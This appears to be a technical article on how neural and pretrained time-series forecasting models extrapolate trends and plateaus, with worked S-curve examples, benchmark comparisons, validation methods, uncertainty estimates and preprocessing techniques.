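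The level of a flat forecast also matters. If a series has reached 98 and its historical average is 50, forecasting a return to 50 is correct for a stationary autoregression but wrong for a driftless random walk. In one simulation, Wolff and colleagues trained their network on horizons up to 12 and then queried it on horizons up to 24. On series without cycles, its forecasts returned to the overall mean, which was reasonable because the simulated processes were stationary and their true conditional means also returned to it.

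Squared error does not favour a flat forecast when a series has a clear trend, because the trend is predictable from past values and is therefore part of the conditional mean. Suppose a series rises by 0.5 per step, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 around the line. After 100 steps, continuing the line gives a typical error of about 1, while a flat forecast is about 50 too low. A network whose forecast flattens on such a series has failed to learn the trend or to extrapolate it. Training it on changes instead of levels would make it return to an average rate of growth rather than an average level.

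Some series fall between these cases because their trend is real but hard to estimate. One example is a random walk whose steps have mean δ and standard deviation σ, observed for n steps. At horizon h, a flat forecast has a squared bias of h²δ². A forecast that continues the average observed step has no bias, but its estimation variance is h²σ²/n. Continuing the trend therefore gives a lower expected squared error only if |δ| is greater than σ/√n. With σ = 1 and n = 100, the threshold is 0.1 per step, so a flat forecast is better for a true drift of 0.05 and worse for a drift of 0.5.

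## How pretrained forecasting models handle trends and plateaus

Whether a forecast should continue a trend depends partly on how long similar trends usually last. A single series rarely contains enough evidence to tell, but other series might. Pretrained forecasting models, also called time-series foundation models, are large networks trained on many series from different fields and then applied to new series without refitting. If most rising series in the training data eventually flattened, such a model could in principle use that pattern when forecasting a new one.

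### From a context to a forecast

A pretrained forecasting model predicts a series from its recent values, called the context. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. The model subtracts the context's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that series in different units have similar scales. It cuts the result into patches, which are short runs of consecutive values, and a small network converts each patch into a list of numbers. A transformer repeatedly updates each list using weighted combinations of the others. The model uses the final lists to calculate several quantiles, including the median, for each future time, and then reverses the rescaling. It predicts all the future times at once, without feeding predictions back in.

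A pretrained model still has to extrapolate after its input is rescaled. Between t = −6 and t = 0, the S-curve has a mean of 11.5 and a standard deviation of 13.8. After rescaling, the last observation of 50 becomes 2.8 and the ceiling of 100 becomes 6.4, far above any value in the context. The model's advantage is that its training data may include similar rises and what followed them.

The context length can also fall outside a model's training range. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (Pichler, Podest and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on increasingly long contexts from ten forecasting tasks, each with at least 50,000 observations. No model became more accurate on average once the context exceeded the length used in training, and eight of the nine got worse. A longer history contains more evidence about a trend, but these models could not always use it.

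### How much of a slope the forecast continues

In *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, Cherif (2026) measured trend extrapolation with a slope-tracking ratio, which is the slope of the forecast over the horizon divided by the slope of the true continuation. A ratio of 1 means the two slopes match, and a ratio of 0 means the forecast is flat.

On the S-curve, continuing the last slope for four time units gives a ratio of 0.55 if the window ends at t = −2, 2.1 if it ends at t = 0, and 4.0 if it ends at t = 4. The third forecast is the most accurate, missing by only 5.3, but it has the worst ratio because the true slope is small. The ratio is therefore most useful when the series still has a clear trend.

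Cherif simulated series with a known trend, a fixed seasonal pattern and random noise, generating twelve random series at each of three noise levels for each type of trend. The table shows the average ratios for 24-step forecasts, measured against the true noise-free continuation.

| Method | Linear trend | Flattening trend | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 1.02 | 1.34 | 0.98 |
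| Theta | 0.66 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Chronos-Bolt is a pretrained, patch-based model from Amazon. Exponential smoothing is a classical method that estimates the current level and slope, giving recent observations more weight. Here it extends them as a straight line and adds the seasonal pattern. Theta is another classical method, which also shrinks trends.

Chronos-Bolt underestimated how far every trend would continue. On flattening trends, it forecast only about half of the remaining rise, so its low ratio there does not mean that it anticipated the plateau well. Exponential smoothing, by contrast, forecast a rise that was about a third too large.

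The ratio of 0.98 for exponential smoothing on exponential trends is surprising, because the method forecasts a straight line, which cannot follow accelerating growth. If the line matched the curve's slope at the end of the context, a ratio of 0.98 would mean the curve's slope increased by only about 4% over the horizon. Either the simulated exponentials were nearly straight, or slopes that were too steep in some runs offset slopes that were too shallow in others.

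Cherif tested only small versions of Chronos models and reports slope-tracking ratios for just one of them. Cherif expects larger versions to behave similarly because they have the same training objective, but did not test this. "Chronos: Learning the Language of Time Series", which introduced the original models, had already reported that they handled linear trends well but struggled with exponential ones, and that they underestimated trends when the context was too short.

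### An overall win on weak trends

Chronos-Bolt nevertheless did best on real data. Cherif forecast 36 series from 19 datasets, each from eight dates with six methods, for a total of 1,728 forecasts. Accuracy was measured by MASE, the mean absolute error divided by the error of a simple seasonal forecast within the context, so lower values are better. Chronos-Bolt averaged 1.19, compared with 1.34 for Theta and 1.66 for exponential smoothing.

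Cherif then divided the series by trend strength, defined as

F = max(0, 1 − Var(R)/Var(T + R)),

where T is the slowly changing trend and R is what remains after removing the trend and the seasonal pattern. A value near 1 means that the trend accounts for nearly all the non-seasonal variation. The median was 0.816.

| Trend strength | Chronos-Bolt | Theta | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
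| Below the median | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Above the median | 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.64 |

Chronos-Bolt's advantage over exponential smoothing was statistically significant only for weak trends. Cherif calls the result for strong trends a tie, although Chronos-Bolt still had the lower average error. With only about 18 series in each half, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Across the eight datasets with below-median trend strength, exponential smoothing had an average MASE of 2.40 and Chronos-Bolt 1.10, but two datasets account for much of this gap. Without the two on which exponential smoothing did worst, the averages are 1.11 and 0.95. The significance test uses ranks, so these two datasets influenced it less than they influenced the averages. Errors on real series can also come from the seasonal pattern, so the comparison cannot show how much of Chronos-Bolt's advantage came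 from shrinking trends.

Cherif suggests using classical methods for strong, clear trends and pretrained models for weak or uncertain ones. But in a test that held out one dataset at a time, a rule that chose between them by trend strength did not beat always using the pretrained model.

The models were also overconfident. The actual value fell within Chronos-Bolt's 80% intervals 77% of the time, and within those of a small version of the original Chronos only 58% of the time.

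### Straight lines and exponentials

Noise and seasonal patterns make it harder to measure how a model responds to a trend. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed many of these complications with SimpleTimeBench, a set of 28 simple artificial processes that includes straight lines, exponentials, waves and random noise. They gave three pretrained models (Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto) 208 values of each series and had them forecast the next 48.

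The mean bias ratio is the proportion of forecasts that err toward the historical mean. An unbiased model would have a ratio of 0.5. On trends and periodic series, the ratio averaged 0.69 for Chronos-2, 0.80 for Moirai and 0.66 for Toto.

This ratio measures how often forecasts miss towards the mean, but not by how much, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large bias. On straight lines, Chronos-2 had a ratio of 0.98 because its forecasts were nearly always slightly too close to the mean. Its error was only about 1% of the error from predicting the historical mean.

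Chronos-2 fell much further short on exponentials. The true changes from step to step were on average 1.90 times the changes it forecast. For a steadily rising forecast, that corresponds to a slope-tracking ratio of about 0.53. Its error was still only 37% of the error from repeating the last value, so it continued the growth but too slowly.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues then fine-tuned Chronos-2, continuing its training on selected examples. Fine-tuning on exponentials alone cut its percentage error on them by more than 50%, and its forecasts followed them closely. Fine-tuning on constants, straight lines, staircases and exponentials together reduced the bias on exponentials by 26% while maintaining good performance on the others. Training on the full benchmark helped much less, reducing the median percentage error only from 58% to 52%.

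The team concluded that the architecture may be unable to learn so many simple patterns at once. The small average improvement is weak evidence for this, because 15 of the 28 processes are noise or other random processes whose future values a model cannot predict from their past. Chronos-2 already forecast several of these random processes nearly as well as possible, so even a perfect model would have improved the average only modestly.

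Fine-tuning on exponentials also doesn't teach a model when exponential growth will end. A model that continued exponentials perfectly would miss the plateau if given only the early phase of the S-curve.

### A predicted decline from a plateau

In August 2026 Google released TimesFM-3, a pretrained model with 330 million parameters. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) compared it with classical methods in *Foundation or Formula*, using 7,200 simulated series from nine known processes. In 12-step forecasts, its average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for every process and series length, while each classical method's average error was at least 2.2 times the best method's for at least one combination of process and length.

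A follow-up extended the forecasts to 48 steps. One of the processes was an S-curve rising from 20 to 200, with noise of standard deviation 3. In the longest series, with 200 observations, growth had almost ended when the forecast began. The true level was about 197 at the start of the forecast and 199.9 at the end, but all three pretrained models predicted a decline.

| Model | Average forecast at step 48 | Share of the way back to the context's mean | MASE over 48 steps |
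|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 146 | 39% | 5.30 |
| TimesFM-3 | 128 | 53% | 8.37 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 98 | 76% | 12.22 |

Repeating the last value had a MASE of 1.11, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA, which automatically selects a linear model of past values and past errors. But repeating the last value is a poor general rule, because in the 12-step test, on shorter S-curves that were still rising, its error was 5.65 times that of the best method.

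The shares in the table come from the curve's formula, which gives a mean of about 66 for the context. A linear autoregression with that mean and φ = 0.984 would also fall from 197 to about 127 after 48 steps. The decline therefore resembles the return to an average described in the previous section, but its cause cannot be inferred from that resemblance. Ebrahim and colleagues state that they cannot establish what in the models causes the decline.

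The training data are one possible explanation, which the study did not test. Only about the last 16 observations were within 10 of the ceiling, so the context was mostly a long low stretch and a steep rise. Both TimesFM models were trained partly on Wikipedia page views and Google search trends, where a surge of interest often fades. Training on many such examples could lead a model to forecast a fall after a similar rise.

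On the other processes, TimesFM-3 also lost its worst-case advantage as the horizon grew. For steps 25 to 48, its error was at worst 1.80 times that of the best method, compared with 1.41 times for AutoARIMA. Ebrahim and colleagues recommend checking long forecasts from these models against the recent level of the series.

### How design choices affect the forecast

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix et al., 2025) examines how a model's patches, inputs and loss affect its forecasts. It mainly compares Chronos-Bolt with the original Chronos, which has a similar transformer, size and training set. Chronos, which does not use patches, rounds each rescaled value to one of a fixed set of levels and learns to predict the next level, much as a language model predicts the next word. Because the highest level is fixed, Chronos's forecasts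 cannot exceed a certain multiple of the context's scale.

Patch size affects how well a model reproduces fast and slow changes. Yu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the network that converts patches into lists of numbers represents fast and slow patterns in nearly perpendicular directions. In a trained Chronos-Bolt with 16 values per patch, the transformer gave most of its weight to the slow patterns. When the context combined a slow wave with a fast one, the model continued the slow wave but largely missed the fast one. A version with one value per patch captured both much better. Large patches therefore explain smooth forecasts better than they explain slopes that are too shallow, because a trend is a slow pattern.

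The way a model represents values also affects its forecasts. Chronos-Bolt represents large values with large internal signals, which can overwhelm a pattern close to zero. Chronos treats different levels more evenly and is more likely to copy what followed a similar pattern earlier in the context. Copying can produce the wrong trend. In one example, a wave grew and then shrank. Chronos matched the recent part to an earlier growing part and forecast renewed growth, while Chronos-Bolt gave a better forecast.

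The training loss influences what a model predicts when several outcomes are possible. Yu and colleagues gave three models a series that jumped randomly between 0 and 1. TimesFM, trained with squared error, predicted values near the mean of 0.5. Chronos-Bolt, trained to predict quantiles, also gave intermediate values, since any number from 0 to 1 is a median of such a series. Chronos, trained to assign probabilities to separate levels, predicted values close to 0 or 1. When the series alternated regularly, all three gave similar forecasts.

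How much a model shrinks a trend depends on both its loss and the mix of outcomes in its training data. Suppose that, among the training series resembling a given context, 60% continue at the same slope and 40% become flat. The best forecast under squared error has 60% of the original slope, while the median forecast keeps the full slope because more than half of the series do. If the percentages were reversed, the best forecast under squared error would have 40% of the slope and the median forecast would be flat.

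### Training data or architecture?

Rescaling could remove a trend from a model's input. In an example from *Tiny-TSM* (2025), the model rescales each value using a rolling mean and standard deviation, which eventually turns a straight line into a constant. If the rolling window contains the latest w values, a rising line settles at √(3(w − 1)/(w + 1)) whatever its slope, which is close to 1.7 for a long window. The typical design described earlier does not have this effect because it rescales the whole context once, so a rising line still rises.

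Two findings suggest that rescaling is not the main cause of weak trend forecasts. Chronos-2 learned to follow exponentials after fine-tuning, without any change to its architecture. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) found weak or reversed responses to linear trends in several pretrained models. It tested six models that rescale the context by its mean and standard deviation, including Chronos-2 and Moirai. Freezing these two statistics did not restore a positive response in the models that lacked one.

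Comparisons of average accuracy also suggest that training data matters. Wen and colleagues found that their standard transformer matched the leading pretrained models on a broad benchmark. Under their training procedure, richer data improved accuracy more than a larger model did. Training only on artificial series, most of them built from periodic patterns, gave the worst results. Combining real and artificial series worked better than using either alone. Their benchmark does not measure trend extrapolation separately, so these results are only indirect evidence of how training data affects it.

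The fine-tuning experiment shows that Chronos-2's architecture can represent exponential growth, so its original weak response must have come from training, including the choice of examples and loss. The experiment does not show that the same model could respond well to every kind of trend and plateau.

### When a shallow trend is the better forecast

A model that shrinks trends will score poorly on any series whose trend continues, like the linear and exponential series in Cherif's simulation. In practice, many trends fade, and even a lasting trend is hard to estimate from noisy data, so a forecast that continues only part of the observed slope can be more accurate on average.

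In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on random walks with a drift, or average step, between −0.05 and 0.05 and noise of standard deviation 1. Each model received 200 values and forecast the next 200. TimesFM-2.5 consistently forecast too small a drift, while Chronos-2 stayed closer to the drift in the values it was given. The researchers consider this an advantage of Chronos-2.

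But preserving the observed drift is not the same as minimising the error. By the rule σ/√n from the previous section, continuing the average observed step beats a flat forecast only if the true drift exceeds about 0.07 per step. Every drift in the experiment was smaller. If the true drift is δ, the multiple of the observed drift that gives the lowest expected squared error is

δ² / (δ² + σ²/n),

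which is one third for δ = 0.05 and about one ninth for δ = 0.025. TimesFM-2.5's underestimates may therefore have been the more accurate forecasts, although Jander and colleagues compared drifts and not forecast errors. They also found that both models' forecasts for stationary autoregressions became nearly flat, but for most of those series the conditional mean does too.

A forecaster doesn't know a series' true drift, but can estimate from a collection of series how much drifts usually vary. If they vary around zero with standard deviation τ, and both the drifts and the noise are normally distributed, the best forecast multiplies the estimated drift by τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of observations. With τ = 0.05 and σ = 1, this multiplier is 0.33 for 200 observations and 0.83 for 2,000. Good pretraining could teach a model to shrink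 trends in this way, with more shrinkage when the context is short or noisy.

SimpleTimeBench's exponentials follow a simple rule exactly, so noise in the slope cannot justify the shallow forecasts. Those forecasts make sense only if exponential growth usually slows down, as it does in the S-curve but not in the test series.

Pretrained models can also extend trends too far. Ebrahim and colleagues used TimesFM-3 to forecast 101 monthly economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. The model's average MASE was 0.61, compared with 0.54 for AutoARIMA, partly because it extended a few recent movements much too far, such as the fall in short-term interest rates during 2024.

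The argument for shrinking trends also doesn't explain why the forecasts declined from the plateau near 200. Shrinking the small remaining slope to zero would have produced a flat forecast at about 197, close to the true values throughout the horizon.

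## How to tell whether a forecast can be trusted beyond the data

Some tests can expose a bad forecast before anyone relies on it, but no test on the existing data can prove that a forecast will hold, because many functions can fit the same training window but differ beyond it.

### Hold out the end of the series

Forecasters often validate a network on a random fifth of the observations. With a time series, this tests only interpolation. Suppose someone observes the S-curve without noise every 0.1 time units from t = −6 to t = 0. A validation point usually has a training point 0.1 away on each side. Even a straight line between those two neighbours would be off by less than 0.05. A ReLU network could therefore have an excellent validation score and still overshoot by 52 at t = 4. Lagged inputs make the problem worse, because neighbouring examples share most of their values.

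A better method is to train the model on the early part of the series and score its forecast on the last stretch, which should be at least as long as the period the forecast needs to cover. The forecaster then repeats this from several starting dates, called origins, refitting the model each time using only data from before that date.

The table applies this to the S-curve, using three simple rules instead of networks. Each entry is the forecast minus the true value two time units after the origin. The rule in the last column assumes exponential growth at the origin's growth rate.

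| Origin | Last slope continued | Last value held | Last growth rate continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = −4 | −6.6 | −10.1 | +0.9 |
| t = −3 | −13.1 | −22.2 | +5.0 |
| t = −2 | −17.1 | −38.1 | +19.4 |
| t = 0 | +11.9 | −38.1 | +47.8 |

At t = 0, a forecaster could calculate only the first three rows. The exponential has the lowest average error in those rows, 8.4 compared with 12.3 for the last slope, but it gives the worst forecast from t = 0. Its errors all have the same sign and grow about four- to sixfold from one origin to the next, a warning that the average hides. A steady pattern like this should count as a failure even when the average is low.

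Passing a test on held-out stretches is evidence only about the kinds of behaviour that occurred in them. Here, none of them included the slowdown after t = 0. The same stretches can also be used to calculate slope-tracking ratios and to check how often the true values fall within the forecast's intervals.

### How long the held-out stretch must be

Aguilar and colleagues calculated how much data beyond the window it takes to choose between two candidate functions. Suppose the candidates differ by a root-mean-square gap of ε inside the window, and that their difference at a distance u past its end is at least r·u. Over a strip of width δ just past the window, the average of u² is δ²/3, so the root-mean-square gap there is at least rδ/√3. A strip of width

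δ ≥ √3·ε/r

therefore guarantees a gap at least as large as the one inside the window. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the strip must be 0.17 time units wide.

A gap of that size may still be too small to detect. The earlier formula, Φ(√n·d/2σ), gives the best method's chance of picking the right candidate, where n is now the number of observations in the strip and d is the root-mean-square gap at those points. With a gap of 0.01, ten observations and noise of 0.1, that chance is only 56%. If the gap keeps growing at the same rate, the strip would have to be about 1.8 time units wide for ten observations to raise the chance to 95%.

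When the training window ends at t = −4 and the noise is 0.1, ten further observations between t = −4 and t = −3.8 give a 74% chance of choosing correctly between the S-curve and the exponential 100e^t. Spreading the ten observations between t = −4 and t = −3 raises that chance to 97%. A forecaster can plan such a test by extending the fitted curves beyond the window and finding where the gap between them is large compared with the noise.

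Aguilar and colleagues tested the method on a sine wave, with 200 training points between −π and 0. They compared four linear regressions with different inputs: the sine and cosine of x, powers of x up to the seventh, powers up to the ninth, and x alone. With 100 validation points between 0 and π, the method always selected the regression on sine and cosine. Cross-validation inside the training window selected it only 81% of the time. The team then narrowed the validation range.

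| Strip width | Share of training window | Accuracy with 10 points | Accuracy with 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 57% | 66% |
| 0.16 | 5.1% | 77% | 90% |
| 0.64 | 20% | 99% | 99% |
| 1.28 | 41% | 100% | 100% |

The formula √3·ε/r gave a width of 0.017 here, and a strip of about that size did worse than cross-validation. The quantity √n·d/σ was a much better guide to whether the strip would beat cross-validation. The strip did so in all 71 settings where this quantity was at least 6, but in only 4 of the 73 settings where it was below 6. The threshold of 6 is specific to this selection rule and these candidates.

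Testing on a strip of data can only rule out models whose predictions differ noticeably within that strip. For example, two S-curves with the same early growth and ceilings of 100 and 200 differ by about 0.12 at t = −3 but by 95 at t = 4.

### Refit the network and compare the continuations

Another test keeps the data fixed and changes the network. The forecaster trains several versions with different random seeds, with ReLU and tanh activations, and with and without layer normalisation. The forecaster then discards any version that fits the training window poorly and plots the predictions of the rest well past the end of the window.

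If the versions of the network disagree, their forecasts depend on choices that the data do not determine. For the S-curve observed up to t = 0, a network that continues the last slope predicts 150 at t = 4, while one whose slope fades at a rate of κ = 1 predicts about 75. At t = 1, they predict 75 and about 66, so the comparison also shows roughly how soon the choice of network starts to matter.

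The true value can fall outside the range between the forecasts. From t = −2, the same two rules predict 53.9 and 22.2 for t = 2, but the S-curve reaches 88.1.

Agreement between networks is harder to interpret because they may share a bias. Changing only the random seed is a particularly weak test, yet forecasters usually build deep ensembles this way. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines a deep ensemble as several models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Rocha and colleagues trained such an ensemble of ReLU networks on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. At distances outside the training range, the ensemble's error was 2.42, but its members disagreed by only 9% of that because they all continued in nearly the same straight line.

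Using different activations reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Tanh networks and networks with layer normalisation both level off eventually, so if both predict a plateau, that is only weak evidence that the series will have one.

### Calculate the tail from the weights

For a time-index network with one hidden layer, the earlier formulas give the long-run forecast. A ReLU network's final slope is Σ a_i·w_i over the units with positive w_i, and a tanh network levels off at c + Σ a_i·sign(w_i). If the forecaster rescaled the series before training, these values need converting back to the original units. For a deeper ReLU network, the final slope can be calculated from the forecasts at two times very far in the future.

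The forecaster then compares the network's final slope with a regression slope over the last stretch of data. If they differ by much more than the regression's standard error, the network may have breakpoints after the training window that change its slope. In a one-layer network, each unit's breakpoint is at −b_i/w_i. If the network saturates, its plateau should stay within any known limits, such as zero for a quantity that can't be negative.

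The estimate of the recent slope is uncertain and depends on which stretch of data the forecaster uses. Suppose the forecaster observes the S-curve every 0.1 time units with noise of 0.1. A regression from t = −1 to t = 0 gives a slope of about 23.3 with a standard error of about 0.1. The true slope at t = 0 is 25, so ignoring the curvature causes an error of about 1.7, much larger than the standard error.

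A match means only that the network continues the recent trend, not that the trend will last. A network that continues the S-curve's exact slope from t = 0 passes this test, even though the curve later flattens. A mismatch isn't always a fault, because a series with a known ceiling should eventually have a slope of zero.

For a lagged-window network, the equivalent check is to run the recursive forecast for many more steps than needed and see whether it settles, and if so where, or grows without bound.

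### Fit a simple equation

Aguilar and colleagues also propose a diagnostic for choosing coordinates, such as x or log x. It uses SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which fits a short equation to the data. The forecaster lists possible terms, such as 1, y and y². SINDy estimates a coefficient for each by least squares, then repeatedly removes terms with small coefficients and refits the rest until the list stops changing. The equation often describes the rate of change, as in y′ = y − 0.01y² for the S-curve.

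The diagnostic, δ_OOD, is the equation's normalised squared error on observations from beyond the window. A value near zero means the equation still holds there. An equation describing a sine with powers of x up to the third had an error close to zero inside the window and 11.6 outside it. When the equation used the sine and cosine of x instead, the error was close to zero both inside and outside.

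Across 35 combinations of functions and coordinates, δ_OOD had a rank correlation of 0.82 with whether the coordinates were labelled right or wrong. It was below 0.0001 for every combination labelled right and above 0.09 for every one labelled wrong.

This separation is less clear than it looks, because the team decided in advance which coordinates to label right or wrong, and at least one label is doubtful. They labeled sin x and cos x as wrong for sin 2x, although its derivative is exactly 2(cos²x − sin²x), which the available terms could express. The 35 combinations also share functions and coordinates, so they are not independent tests. On real data on planetary orbits, the right coordinates scored 0.012 and one wrong pair scored 0.037, so a cutoff chosen from the artificial examples would not work there.

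The diagnostic can't rank coordinates when none of them leads to an equation on the list. For example, all four coordinates tried for tanh(5 sin x cos 2x) scored between 0.19 and 1. Like the near-boundary test, the diagnostic also needs observations from beyond the window. It is therefore mainly useful for screening many possible coordinates before comparing full forecasts.

Many of the team's experiments removed coefficients smaller in magnitude than 0.05. In the S-curve's equation, y′ = y − 0.01y², this would delete the term that produces the ceiling and leave an equation for exponential growth. If the forecaster measured y as a fraction of the ceiling, the same coefficient would be −1 and the term would be kept.

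### Why uncertainty estimates can fail

A forecaster might prefer a network that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. Two common estimates are the disagreement within an ensemble and the distance from the new input to the training data. Rocha and colleagues tested both on a radial chirp, f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²), a wave whose ripples get closer together farther from the origin. They trained networks on 1,200 points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and tested them at distances of 2.2 to 4.

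The function depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u increases by 2π. The training data cover u from 1 to 4.84, and the test region covers u from 4.84 to 16. Test points with u between 7.28 and 11.12, or between 13.57 and 16, therefore repeat values from the training data. These made up 56.3% of the test points. Someone who knew the repeating rule could work out the function's values there from the training data.

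An ensemble of six networks had an error of 4.43 on these points and 4.21 on the others, although the true function stays between −1 and 1. In both groups, the disagreement between the networks was only about a quarter of the error, so it made the predictions look more reliable than they were. Checking the predictions against the known range would have exposed many of the errors.

The points whose answers could be determined from the data were on average 1.16 from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for the others. If one point were picked at random from each group, the answerable point would be farther from the training data 69% of the time. Ensemble disagreement was similarly misleading, since it would be higher for the answerable point 67% of the time. Rocha and colleagues conclude that adding an uncertainty estimate to a fitted network cannot work in general, because what the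 data determine depends on which rule one assumes.

The ranking is backwards only as a measure of whether someone who knew the rule could answer. The network was badly wrong in both groups and slightly worse on the answerable points, so high uncertainty about its predictions there was appropriate.

The ranking also depends on where the test region ends. If it ended at a distance of 3.68 instead of 4, it would exclude the outermost answerable band. Half of the remaining unanswerable points would then be closer than the answerable ones and half farther away, so distance would separate the two kinds no better than chance. For a forecaster, the more serious problem is that the ensemble's disagreement was much smaller than its error.

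### The case for ensembles

The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, citing benchmarks on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but adds that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) likewise uses disagreement between three models to detect extrapolation, and names the amount of computation this takes as the critical limitation. Detecting extrapolation is of little use by itself when the input is a time index, because every future time is unfamiliar and the forecaster still needs to know how large the error might be.

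The strongest evidence for using ensembles to judge forecasts beyond the data comes from Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*. They trained an ensemble of 40 small ReLU networks to reproduce formulas used in simulations of turbulent flow, withholding one part of the input space in the first test and the other part in the second. In both tests, the ensemble scored the best of five methods on a measure that penalises both errors and misplaced confidence.

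In the second test, the largest errors were not at the points farthest from the training data. Only the ensemble's uncertainty reflected this, while the other methods' uncertainty varied with distance.

This shows that disagreement can provide information that distance does not. However, the scores appear to cover the whole input space, including the training region, so some of the ensemble's advantage may come from familiar inputs. Grogan and colleagues also found that the ensemble was overconfident at the edge of the training data, which for a time series means the first steps of the forecast.

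These findings are compatible with those of Rocha and colleagues. Disagreement between networks trained from different random seeds helps show how far a forecast can be trusted when the seeds lead to different predictions beyond the data, but not when the architecture makes all the networks predict the same thing there.

### The case for distance

Others argue that uncertainty should increase with distance from the data. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple measure, the average distance to the K nearest training points. With a time index and regular observations, this is the forecast horizon plus a constant, so a series that has flattened gets the same uncertainty as one that is rising steeply at the same horizon.

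In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) assume a limit on how fast the true function can change. If the function's slope never exceeds L, its value at a new point can differ from its value at a known point by at most L times the distance between them. Their method combines this kind of limit with the network's structure to bound the network's error. The guarantee holds only if L is large enough, and in practice they estimate L from the training data.

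The S-curve shows how that estimate can fail. Between t = −8 and t = −4, its slope never exceeds 1.8. Using this as L would limit the value at t = 0 to about 9, but the true value is 50. The correct L is 25, which allows anything up to about 102, so the limit is too loose to be of much use to the forecaster.

In one comparison, the team fitted cos x between −2π and 2π. Their bounds contained the true value at every test point, while those of a Gaussian process, a standard method for estimating uncertainty, missed it 36% of the time. But the test points came from the same range as the training data, so the comparison did not test the bounds beyond it. The bounds were also wide, averaging 2.07 on either side of the prediction. Since cos x stays between −1 and 1, predicting zero everywhere with a bound of 1 on either side would also have contained every true value.

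Distance from the data is harder to account for when a model has several inputs. In *Draining Fictitious Knots*, Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026) found a flaw in their earlier method, which treated each input separately. Given data at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), a key part of its error bound fell to zero at those points and also at (−1, 2), where there were no data. With their correction, uncertainty increased with distance at between 98% and 99% of test points, up from about 85%. The flaw does not arise with a single input such as time.

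The same paper allows for measures of distance other than the straight-line one, which offers a way to handle the chirp experiment. If distance depended on sin u and cos u, only the answerable points would lie close to training points. But to choose that measure, the forecaster would already have to know that the function repeats in u.

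## Preparing the data: differencing, detrending and rescaling

Forecasts often fail because future values fall outside the range of the training data. A forecaster can sometimes avoid this by transforming the series, training the network on the transformed values and reversing the transformation on the network's forecasts. A suitable transformation turns a growing series into one that stays within the range seen in training, but every transformation relies on an assumption about how the series will continue.

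### Differencing

Differencing replaces each value with the change since the previous one, d(t) = y(t) − y(t−1). The network predicts future changes, and the forecaster adds them to the last observed value.

A straight line has constant differences, so the network only has to return a constant, which even a tanh network can do at any distance. When the predicted differences are added up, the tail of the forecast becomes a straight line if they level off and a parabola if they continue along a straight line.

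Sampled once per time unit, the S-curve has differences of 7.2, 15.0 and 23.1 at t = −2, −1 and 0. The next four are 23.1, 15.0, 7.2 and 2.9. If the training window ends at t = 0, every future change is within the training range, but the changes come in a different order. A change of 15.0 is followed by a larger one before the bend and a smaller one after it. Suppose a ReLU network receives only the latest change and continues the line through its last two training pairs. Its predicted changes grow from 31.6 to 59.3, and it forecasts 231 for t = 4, where the true value is 98.2. The same construction without differencing forecasts 357. Differencing therefore reduces the error, but the network still predicts continued growth as the curve levels off.

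Errors in the predicted changes also accumulate. If every predicted change is too high by b, the forecast is too high by h·b after h steps. Independent errors with standard deviation s partly cancel, leaving a typical error of s√h.

### Detrending

To detrend a series, the forecaster fits a simple function of time, usually a straight line, subtracts it from the data, and trains the network on the remainder. The forecast is the extended function plus the network's prediction of the remainder. Because the fitted function extrapolates the trend, the choice of activation function matters less, provided the remainder stays within its training range.

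Subtracting a linear trend from the S-curve leaves a remainder that goes outside its training range. A line fitted to the values from t = −6 to t = 0 has a slope of 7.6. The remainder lies between −9.4 and 13.6 inside that window but reaches 36.5 at t = 2. If the network predicts that the remainder will return to zero, the forecast for t = 4 is 66.7, which is much too low. The line keeps rising and passes the curve's ceiling of 100 at about t = 8.4.

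### Logarithms

Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line. The network still has to extrapolate that line, which is why logarithms barely helped the tanh network in the power-law experiment. Differencing the logarithms solves this problem if growth is exponential, because the growth rate is then constant.

The table compares four simple forecasts of the S-curve, each for four time units after the window ends. The windows start at t = −6. The forecast in the last column is made by repeating the latest change in the logarithm.

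| Window ends at | True value | Last difference repeated | Average difference repeated | Fitted line continued | Last growth rate repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = −2 | 88.1 | 40.6 | 23.6 | 20.3 | 476 |
| t = 0 | 98.2 | 142.4 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 597 |
| t = 4 | 100.0 | 110.0 | 137.4 | 147.5 | 110.9 |

The average difference gives the best forecast from t = 0 only because slow early growth happens to offset the recent fast growth. From t = 4, it is far too high.

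Logarithms give the worst forecasts before the bend but the earliest warning of it. The ordinary differences are still rising at t = 0, but the change in the logarithm has already fallen from 0.97 at t = −3 to 0.92, 0.81 and 0.62 over the next three steps. Extrapolating this decline is risky too. If the change keeps falling by 0.19 per step, the forecast reaches 100.6 at t = 3, close to the true ceiling, and then falls to about 35 by t = 6.

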